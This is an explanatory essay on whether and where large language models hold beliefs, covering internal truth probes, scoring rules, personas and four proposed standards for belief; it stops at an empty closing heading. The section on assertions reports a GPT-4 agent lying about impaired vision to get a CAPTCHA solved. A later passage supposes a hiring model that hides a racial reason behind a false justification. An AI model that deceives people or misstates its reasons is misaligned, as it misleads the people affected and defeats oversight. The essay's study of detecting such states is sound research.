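# Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for locating a language model's beliefs

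## Language models, degrees of belief and internal probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. People who use applications built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, routinely talk about what the model knows or thinks. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true. Those who think it might be also disagree about whether the beliefs would be in the model's raw probabilities, in an idealized author whose writing the model could continue, in the assistant character that users meet, or in the numbers the model computes before producing its output. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed that a state inside a model is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across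 subjects and used by the model. Applying their proposal requires some knowledge of how these models compute, how to represent a belief as a number, and how researchers read a model's internal states.

### How a language model works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors at a given layer are called the model's activations at that layer.

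Information travels only forwards along the text. In "New Orleans is in", the vector for "Orleans" can take up information from "New" but not from "in". Only the vector at the last token can therefore reflect the whole string, and the final layer's version of that vector alone determines the output distribution, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the string and runs the model again.

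The probabilities come from training. Developers give the model the start of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. Repeating this over a large part of the internet produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In one common form, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable.

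Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a base model might put equal probability on a compliment and a crude insult. After post-training by raters instructed to favour neutrality, the likely continuation is "a well-known politician". The base model's split reflects how people write about Frump, but it is much less clear whether the post-trained model's answer is any closer to being an opinion.

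### Why assertions do not settle the matter

We can't reliably find out what a language model believes by asking it, as we would a person, because the same model can assert a claim in response to one prompt and deny it in response to another. For example, a model will probably say the earth is flat if the prompt opens like a flat-earth pamphlet, and that it is round if the prompt opens like an encyclopedia entry.

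Post-trained assistants vary too. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point to earlier experiments in which assistants gave more false answers when the prompt included the biography of a less-educated user. They also cite OpenAI's account of a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision. In its private scratchpad, the agent wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot, which contradicted what it told the person.

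Better questions don't obviously help, for reasons that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, set out. A model's reply to "what do you really believe?" comes out of the same process as any other reply, and training need not make the model consult some inner record first. Everything in the prompt, and everything missing from it, can shape the answer, so no prompt is neutral. There is also less conduct to go on. Someone who keeps putting money into the stock market shows that they expect it to rise even if they never mention it, whereas a plain language model only produces text. (Systems that retrieve web pages or run code leave a richer record, though what they do still depends on the prompt.)

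Reading belief directly from the output distribution fails for a different reason. The distribution gives how probable a sentence is as text, which is different from how likely it is to be true. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated sentences about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.63 between a sentence's truth and the log probability the model assigned to it. For the affirmative versions, the correlation was +0.85.

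### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain more likely than not and would not be astonished by a dry day. Credences are probabilistically coherent when they obey the probability axioms:

- no credence is negative;
- a logically certain proposition gets 1;
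- if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Coherent credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, and a coherent person is never more confident of "A and B" than of A. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains.

Coherent credences can still be wildly wrong, so we also need to compare them with the facts. One way is to check calibration. A person is calibrated if about 70% of the propositions in which they have credence 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is a weak test by itself, because someone who answers 0.5 for every sentence on a list is perfectly calibrated if half the sentences are true, even though their answers don't distinguish the true sentences from the false ones.

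The Brier score does better. It is the squared gap between the credence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over propositions, so a perfect score is 0 and the person who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Herrmann and Levinstein turn it into a payment scheme in which a forecaster who announces *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If the forecaster's actual credence is, say, 0.7, the expected payment is 0.7 times the payment if true plus 0.3 times the payment if false.

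| Announced credence | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects the highest payment from announcing 0.7, and the same holds for any other credence. For an actual credence *p* and an announcement *x*, the expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)². The announcement affects only the last term, which is zero when *x* = *p* and lowers the payment otherwise. A score is strictly proper when announcing one's actual credence, and only that, maximizes the expected payment. Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.58 from announcing 0.7 and 0.70 from announcing 1, so the scheme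 would pay people to exaggerate.

The right payments can thus get human forecasters to report their actual degrees of belief. A language model has no money and, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, it is unclear that it would care about money if it had any. Training may not be a substitute for payment. Although the usual pre-training loss is itself a strictly proper score, it scores probabilities for the next token, which can differ greatly from probabilities of truth, as the Paris example shows.

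### How researchers train a probe

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look for a language model's beliefs in its internal computation, where they can inspect and alter every number, which they can't do with people. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that estimates whether a sentence is true from the language model's activations, without seeing the sentence itself.

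To train a linear probe, a researcher collects simple sentences whose truth value is beyond dispute and that the model has very probably learned enough to judge. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" gets the label 1, and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" gets 0. The researcher runs each sentence through the model and saves the activation vector **h** at the final token of one chosen layer, because that position has had access to everything before it. (Some take the full stop as the final token and others the last word; Levinstein and Herrmann tried both and found little difference.) A logistic classifier then converts each vector into a number between 0 and 1:

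probe output = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the outputs are as close as possible to the labels, while the language model itself stays fixed. The weights **w** define a direction in the space of activations. If true sentences fall towards one end of it and false sentences towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler method that needs no fitting, which subtracts the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones.

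The important test of a probe is how well it does on held-out sentences, which were not used to train it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can score 1 even if its numbers are badly calibrated.

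Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences about classes of animals. They chose the layer at which true and false sentences were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, trained on 70% of the sentences and tested on the other 30%. The AUROC was 1.0. When they repeated this with a copy of the network that had random weights, the logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.50, so the original probe had detected something the network learned in pre-training. The control doesn't show whether that was truth or a feature that happens to accompany truth in short sentences about animals, such as two words that often occur together.

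Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate another difference between a probe's output and a credence with the example of a forecaster who is paid for accurate stock predictions. The forecaster's only source is an uncle who is reliably wrong, so the forecaster should predict the opposite of whatever the uncle expects. Every forecast then depends entirely on the uncle's opinions, but none is an opinion he holds. A probe is in the forecaster's position because training penalizes the probe's errors, not the language model's. The probe will therefore use any informative pattern, whatever role that pattern plays in the model.

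Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, to see how the output changes. If pushing a sentence's activations towards the "false" end makes the model more likely to answer "FALSE" when asked for a verdict, the direction at least affects the output on that task, which a successful probe alone doesn't show.

### The objection from next-token prediction

All of this assumes that there may be something for a probe to find. Shanahan argues that there isn't in the bare model, without the software that turns it into a chatbot. He holds that prompting a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" or "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" asks which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The first completion is true of the real world and the second of a novel, but the model does the same thing in both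 cases. He concludes that a system could know that "Burundi" usually comes after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing a fact that those words express, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one.

Shanahan concludes from this that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts. Separately, he argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and that the bare model has no access to anything it could check its words against. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contains a conditional version of the objection, which is that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between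 tokens.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) clarifies that his objection concerns when the word "belief" applies without caveats. He rejects the interpretation that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so could never believe anything. He finds the word misleading for a passive function from text to probabilities, but progressively less misleading as that function becomes part of a system that converses, sees images, retrieves pages or moves a robot's arm.

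Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about her returns can still have beliefs about companies, and those beliefs are probably how she gets the returns. Likewise, a model whose only objective is to predict tokens may track what is true because doing so improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein add that natural selection maximizes reproductive fitness, yet it has produced creatures that track the truth in some domains some of the time. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) makes a related point about the word "just". A critic could say that a model doesn't even predict tokens and only multiplies numbers. Anyone who rejects that because the training objective concerns tokens has already accepted a description above the level of arithmetic and needs a reason to stop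 at tokens.

This refutes the claim that a next-token predictor *cannot* be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann claim little more than that such sensitivity is possible. They call truth-tracking a live hypothesis and leave it to experiments to test whether models do it.

It remains unproved that tracking truth helps a language model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite evolutionary models in which selection favours misperception, or favours not learning from the environment at all. A training corpus also contains novels, propaganda and honest mistakes, and to predict those a model has to track what the writer would write, whether or not it is true. Tracking both presumably helps, but how much each contributes is unknown and has to be tested.

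The investor analogy is weakest on Shanahan's second consideration. The investor sees prices and company results, whereas a model in pre-training receives only text. In a note to the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann answer that a model can update in two ways, permanently during training and temporarily from information in a prompt. This doesn't settle whether what the model updates is *about* the world. They concede that they have not fully answered the worry that a model's internal states might not be the kind of thing that can be true or false. Most people's beliefs about Burundi also rest on text and hearsay, which may help their case, although those people learned what a country is by other means.

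In the same journal version, a state that tracks truth counts as a belief only if the tracking also guides action, and nothing in the reply shows that it does. The reply also doesn't identify whose belief it would be. A model that can continue both the flat-earth pamphlet and the encyclopedia entry may well keep track of the Earth's shape in order to do either. The comparison with the investor doesn't help determine which of the model's voices, if any, the belief belongs to, because the investor has only one voice.

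## Four candidates for a model's belief

A language model can write in many voices, so anyone who attributes a belief to it has to choose where that belief is. The four candidates are the raw mixture of speakers that a base model can imitate, an idealized author, the assistant persona, and the output of an internal probe. We can define each candidate as a rule that assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1, and compare the numbers for the same proposition.

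### One claim, four numbers

Suppose the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis is false, and a base model has learned to imitate three speakers who write about it. A specialist has weight 0.1 and affirms the claim with probability 0.05, an ordinary poster has weight 0.6 and affirms it with probability 0.7, and a wellness writer has weight 0.3 and affirms it with probability 0.9. All the numbers in this example are invented.

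| Candidate | Rule for a proposition *A* | Knuckle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mixture | average chance of affirming *A*, weighted over all speakers | 0.695 |
| Idealized author | chance that a truthful expert affirms *A* | 0.05 |
| Assistant persona | probability the assistant states for *A* | 0.15 (stipulated) |
| Internal probe | probe's output on the activations for *A* | 0.10 (stipulated) |

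In symbols, the raw mixture is

m(*A*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*A*),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of speaker *i*, meaning the probability that *i* is the one writing, and *c*ᵢ(*A*) is the chance that *i* affirms *A*. For the knuckle claim this is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.695. A researcher could estimate it by asking the base model a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The estimate is never quite the raw mixture, because the wording of any question is some evidence about who is writing.

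The probability of affirming a claim is also different from credence in it. The ordinary poster's 0.7 might mean that 70% of such people are sure that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and 30% are sure that it doesn't. In that case, 0.695 is a good forecast of whether the next writer will affirm the claim, but nobody, real or simulated, is 69.5% confident in it. Similarly, an honest specialist with a credence of 0.05 would probably never affirm the claim. Treating the mixture as a degree of belief therefore requires an argument.

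The idealized author comes from the same model by conditioning. If the question follows a passage that only the specialist could have written, all the weight moves to the specialist and the answer is 0.05. Real passages are less decisive. Bayes' rule multiplies each speaker's weight by the probability that this speaker would write the passage, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the passage is *r* times as probable from the specialist as from either of the others, the new mixture is

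(0.005*r* + 0.69) / (0.1*r* + 0.9).

With *r* = 1 the passage carries no information and the result is still 0.695. With *r* = 100 the result is 0.11, and it approaches 0.05 as *r* grows. So the idealized author is a limit, and any actual prompt ("The following is from a rheumatology textbook") moves the result only part of the way to 0.05.

To measure the assistant persona's belief in a claim, we ask the chat model how probable the claim is and take the number it states. If it answers only yes or no, we can ask many times and take the share of yes answers. The two methods can disagree, since an assistant that replies "No, I'd put it at about 15%" every time gets 0.15 from the first and 0 from the second.

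The probe's number is its output for the sentence "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". It is the only one of the four numbers that doesn't depend on what any speaker would say.

### Simulators and the Assistant

The idea of the raw mixture comes mostly from a view of base models that the pseudonymous writer janus set out in *Simulators* (2022), and that Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a pretrained model on this view as an engine that can generate a vast range of characters to suit the context. One prompt yields a knowledgeable physician and another a paranoid conspiracy theorist. If that is right, the mixture is the obvious opinion to attribute to the engine itself, since every other opinion in the system belongs to a character. But the same view gives us a reason to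 doubt that the engine has opinions. Beckmann and Butlin point out that it could be taken to mean that the system contains no individuals, only a model quite unlike an agent and a stream of short-lived roles.

Andreas (2022) formalizes this in *Language Models as Agent Models* by supposing a population of agents, each with beliefs and desires. An agent drawn at random forms an intention to communicate something that fits its beliefs and desires, then writes a document. A model of the resulting text isn't initially tied to any one set of beliefs, but the context narrows down what a hypothetical author believes. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", for example, a model has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, even though the belief is false and rare.

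The knuckle example works in the same way. Once a text has affirmed the claim, the specialist's weight falls from 0.10 to less than 0.01 and the wellness writer's rises from 0.30 to 0.39. The idealized author shifts the weights the other way, by supplying text that a careless writer would be unlikely to produce. The awkward part is that we choose the specialist over the wellness writer because we expect the specialist to be right. The model contains both, and nothing in Andreas's account makes either of them the model's own voice.

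Post-training might supply the missing preference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. People who use a chatbot interact mainly with this character. The paper formally treats post-training as updating a probability distribution. Pre-training leaves the model with various hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted its response and less to those that didn't.

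We can apply this by treating the three speakers as hypotheses about who the Assistant is. If training multiplied the specialist's weight by 55 relative to the others, the formula above would give a chance of about 0.15 that the Assistant affirms the claim, with 86% of the weight on the specialist. On this view, the raw mixture, the idealized author and the assistant persona differ only in how much weight each speaker gets. Real post-training does more than change these weights. Marks and colleagues allow that it can teach the Assistant things no earlier character knew, such as how to call a particular software tool. A stated probability of 15% could also come from a single, consistently doubtful persona rather than a mixture of confident speakers.

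Some of the evidence for the model bears directly on belief. Researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who uses those names is more likely to be from that period, so training on them made a nineteenth-century Assistant more probable. It is hard to see why else bird names would change an answer about the number of states. However, this result only concerns what the Assistant says, and the network may still represent the modern number somewhere.

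Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs, much as we do about those of a character in a novel, but more problematic to attribute beliefs to the underlying model. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character. The result of post-training is still a distribution, and each conversation conditions it further, so the 0.15 might well rise to 0.3 after a page of credulous conversation about joints.

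They also leave open whether the Assistant is the only agent. At one extreme, the model is itself an agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, so its belief could differ from the Assistant's 0.15. At the other, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, so only the Assistant could hold the belief.

### Which entity holds the belief

Philosophers have also approached this by asking what a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute about whether language models really believe anything by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists say this is what a belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs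 are beliefs. He considers the objection that chatbots are too erratic to interpret, and replies that a core of consistency is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if the system has none on some subjects.

The most familiar answer is that the believer is the model, meaning the architecture and its trained weights. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from Chalmers. A model in this sense is an abstract object, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to apparently learns what we tell it. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. A further complication is that the raw mixture's 0.695 and the assistant's 0.15 in the knuckle example come from different models, because post-training changes the weights. Someone who thinks the weights hold the beliefs should see no conflict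 between these numbers.

If the believer were a piece of hardware running the model, a user could talk to several believers in one conversation without noticing. A service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each machine handles many other people's conversations at the same time. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world but is still a real thing that customers put items in.

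The analogous entity for a language model is what philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers instead chooses the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. When a service switches models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length, the thread continues, but one virtual instance ends and another begins.

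Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads because a model's internal state doesn't transfer when another model takes over the conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that its attention mechanism retrieves later. Only the weights that computed those vectors can use them, so a new model has to reread the transcript and compute its own. Their example is an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and it helped steer the line to "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have those two words without the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end with "habit".

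This argument is strong for anyone who thinks beliefs are internal states. It is weaker for an interpretationist, who could accept that the internal states changed and still find that one set of beliefs predicts the whole conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He thinks successive steps of computation share only a transcript and a set of weights, which is too little for any lasting interlocutor. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). The number alone is weak evidence, because a lot of information can flow through a system that has no beliefs. The "rabbit" case is better evidence, because the channels in that case carry something that works like an intention.

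Virtual instances have a problem of their own, because the model's character can change completely within a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe conversations in which a user keeps asking the assistant about its own experience until it presents itself as a conscious being, which they call Aura. In one such conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B, they moved the stored vectors at the assistant's own tokens about 15% back towards the ordinary assistant, without changing the transcript. They asked the model who it was ten times without the edit and ten times with it. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. The result comes from one model and one conversation, and they call it preliminary, but it suggests that a persona is a definite internal condition carried from earlier tokens to later ones.

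Beckmann and Butlin also propose two ways a persona could be the believer. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds in succession. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, so every conversation with that persona is with the same mind. They regard both views as serious alternatives to the virtual instance and don't choose among the three.

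The choice matters if one user shows the assistant a sound study of knuckle-cracking and its stated probability falls to 0.05, while another shows it a persuasive but mistaken article and the probability rises to 0.40. If the believer is a virtual instance, or a persona within one, two believers disagree. On the model-persona view, one believer holds both credences at once. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because the difference in experience explains the difference in belief. That explains the conflict, but it also means that we can't give a single answer about what the assistant believes about knuckles without specifying a conversation.

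Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) takes an interpretationist view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman therefore attribute beliefs to instances rather than to the model as a whole, which is too inconsistent to predict in this way. On this account, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever the prompt tells it to pursue. Beckmann and Butlin object that this would fail to predict Aura's behavior, because users can reach Aura without instructing the model to behave that way. If they are right, interpretationism gives a reason to attribute beliefs to personas.

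### Which measurement reads the belief

We still need a way to find out what the believer's credence is. The assistant's 0.15 and the probe's 0.10 could be imperfect measurements of one belief or accurate measurements of two. Similarly, if two thermometers read 15 and 10 degrees, at least one is wrong if they are in the same room, but they may both be right if they are in different rooms.

The list of four candidates mixes possible believers with instruments for measuring belief, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. The assistant persona is a possible believer, and the rule attached to it is to measure its beliefs by asking. An internal probe is only an instrument. A researcher could train one on a base model or a chat model, and could apply it to a bare sentence or to one in the middle of a conversation with Aura. Researchers can also study the assistant without asking what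 it believes, since its credence might show up better in whether it recommends a treatment for cracked knuckles than in any percentage it states.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, separate the two questions. They treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each of the model's replies as a noisy measurement of it. In one of their three settings, the hidden number is the model's degree of belief that a patient has chronic kidney disease. In separate prompts, they ask the model to state a probability, decide whether to test the patient, or respond to a bet. They inferred the hidden number from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the rest, with 500 cases per setting and 16 prompts per case. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements,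 especially in the strongest models, which gives some support to the assistant's rule.

A single number that predicts so many replies is good evidence that the replies have something in common. It doesn't show what holds the belief, which Smolin and Wilder investigate separately. They let a model reason for a while, split the run into several independent continuations, and compare the beliefs they infer from each. Because beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, they conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish what a particular instance believes from what the model believes without that context. They don't claim to have settled which entity is the right one to attribute beliefs to.

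The two questions are separate, but a theory of belief can constrain the answers to both. Interpretationists hold that behaviour settles what a believer believes, so a probe is at best a shortcut to predicting behaviour. If the probe's 0.10 predicted the assistant's behaviour worse than 0.15 did, an interpretationist would discard the probe's number. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states could keep the 0.10 and conclude that the assistant's report was inaccurate, provided the probe had found the right state.

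Researchers who found a state that met these criteria would still have to show whether it belonged to the model or to a character the model was playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses probes to test whether a model that asserts outdated science while playing Darwin also represents it as true. If the probe's result changed with the role, it would reflect the character, but if it stayed the same, it might reflect something the model represents whichever character is speaking.

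## The four standards and the case for looking inside the model

The proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, which appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in March 2025, gives conditions for telling whether a probe has found what a model believes or only something that accompanies truth. The conditions apply to a state inside the model together with a method of decoding it, such as a probe:

- Accuracy: the decoded verdicts are mostly right on questions where we can expect the model to know the answer.
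- Coherence: the verdicts roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, extend to logical combinations of sentences, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works for cities, numbers, job candidates and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way an agent relies on belief, to produce its output.

All four standards come in degrees, and there is no set threshold for meeting them. The better a state meets the standards, the more it helps to think of it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no state in any model meets them well, in which case they think it would be much less helpful to attribute beliefs to models. They give no rule for weighing one standard against another.

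The standards serve two aims. The state should play the role of a belief in the model, and calling it a belief should be useful to interpreters. The use standard comes from the first aim, because beliefs guide action on both everyday and decision-theoretic accounts. Accuracy and coherence are included because beliefs should help explain why the models perform so well. Uniformity mostly serves the second aim, since we can't learn anything new from a probe that works only on subjects where we already know the answers.

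The aims can conflict. Herrmann and Levinstein wouldn't count a state as a belief if it were too scattered through the network for anyone to read, even if it did everything a belief does. Oddly, this means that a state could become a belief because someone built a better instrument, without any change in the model. That is acceptable in a guide to when the word "belief" is worth using, but it would be strange in a theory of what beliefs are.

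### The argument for looking inside

We can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Bets like this, and payments based on the Brier score, work only on someone who cares about the payoff. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a language model does. They add that a model's behaviour gives us little basis for interpreting it, because the model makes no long-term plans, has no body and only outputs probabilities for tokens. It also lacks the evolutionary and cultural history that helps us understand other people.

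A language model's internals are fully accessible, and researchers can reset the model so that every trial starts from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look inside the model for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that the model uses to determine its output.

This is an argument about evidence. They grant that many theories of belief don't require any such tag, and that people explained each other's actions by beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain. But they argue that behavioural evidence is worse for language models than for people, while internal evidence is better. The argument therefore weakens if models start to do more, or if researchers can't examine their internals.

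Doubts about whether models care about payoffs are reasonable but matter less than they seem to. Smolin and Wilder offered models bets for points, such as winning four points if a patient has kidney disease and losing one if not. Someone who wants points should accept that bet at any credence above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. On a scale anchored to their stated probabilities, the strongest models switched from declining to accepting close to the thresholds that the odds implied. Hypothetical bets can therefore be informative, but they lack the guarantee of honest reporting that a strictly proper score gives with a person who wants the money.

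The claim about thin behaviour is now harder to defend. It was fair when applied to chatbots, but today's agents search the web, run programs and edit files, sometimes for hours on one task. Many of their choices involve trade-offs, so they work rather like bets. Suppose an agent repairing a program can spend one minute checking for a software library, or skip the check and lose 20 minutes if the library is missing (the numbers are invented). If it wants only to save time, it should check when its credence that the library is missing exceeds 5%. An agent that skips the check is acting as if its credence is below 5%, so we can infer this without asking it. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting many replies from one number also counts against the claim, although they tested single decisions, not long tasks with tools.

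However, the inference from the skipped check assumed that the agent wants to save time. An agent that had only picked up the habits of programmers who never check would skip it whatever its credence. We could separate these explanations by observing enough choices, but only if the agent's beliefs and desires stayed fixed from one choice to the next. We can't assume they do, because a different prompt may bring out a different character. So there is now enough behaviour to interpret, but Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt that behaviour alone will reveal *stable* beliefs still applies.

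The claim about access is true only for people who have the model's weights, which excludes outside researchers for most commercial models. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that seeing every number in a model is different from understanding its algorithm.

They also give a reason for looking inside that doesn't depend on how much a model does. Suppose a model interviews job candidates for a company and justifies its recommendations. It might reject someone because of race but cite a lack of experience. Its justification is part of its behaviour, so collecting more justifications wouldn't help much. A reliable reading of its beliefs could at least show whether it represents the candidate as inexperienced.

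### Where the standards come from

Theorists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) summarizes Savage's theorem, which treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to "dry" if it rains and "dry but encumbered" if it doesn't. The agent's preferences among acts must satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which implies that states in which two acts have the same outcome shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers. If the axioms hold, exactly one credence function, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit, represents the agent as maximizing expected utility.

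The theorem doesn't settle whether these credences are real states that cause behaviour or only a summary of the preferences. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean real states, because a summary would give no insight into how a model works. Herrmann and Levinstein are also looking for real states. They keep the probability axioms from this tradition but don't start from preferences, because it is unclear that models have any.

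Accuracy and coherence also come from Donald Davidson's work on how we could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. We have to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and that their beliefs largely fit together. This is the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Donald Davidson* divides into correspondence and coherence.

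In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. Lewis's version of charity attributes to Karl the beliefs we would have had with his evidence and training, including any mistakes. The rationalization principle requires Karl's behaviour to maximise expected utility given his beliefs and desires. Lewis comes closest to a uniformity standard in preferring reasonably uniform and simple rules for assigning meanings to Karl's sentences, but this preference concerns Karl's language, not his brain.

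Lewis's physical facts include the state of every particle in Karl's body, so his evidence would cover a model's internal states too. But expecting to find a separate representation there departs from his approach. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains that Lewis thought the existence of such representations was a plausible speculation about brains but not part of the concept of belief. For Lewis, we assign contents to someone's mental states much as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of how the states relate to one another. A temperature doesn't itself represent a number. On this view, a model with no truth direction could still have beliefs.

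The closest relative of the four standards comes from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess such explanations, Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

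- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding includes misrepresentation in her list because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, since any state that can mark a sentence as true can mark a false sentence as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects to tying representation to a particular task because doing so makes explanations less general. Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion is harder to test than Harding's because it is rarely clear what a model is doing with a belief. Harding's list has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity.

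Information can be present without accuracy, although Herrmann and Levinstein say that the two correspond directly, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs them in its own criteria for truth probes. The opinions of the forecaster's reliably wrong uncle are inaccurate, but they carry as much information as those of a reliably right uncle would. The difference hardly matters for an internal state, because a probe can learn to reverse a reliably wrong signal, but it does matter for a speaker whose words we take at face value.

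### Applying the standards to a speaker

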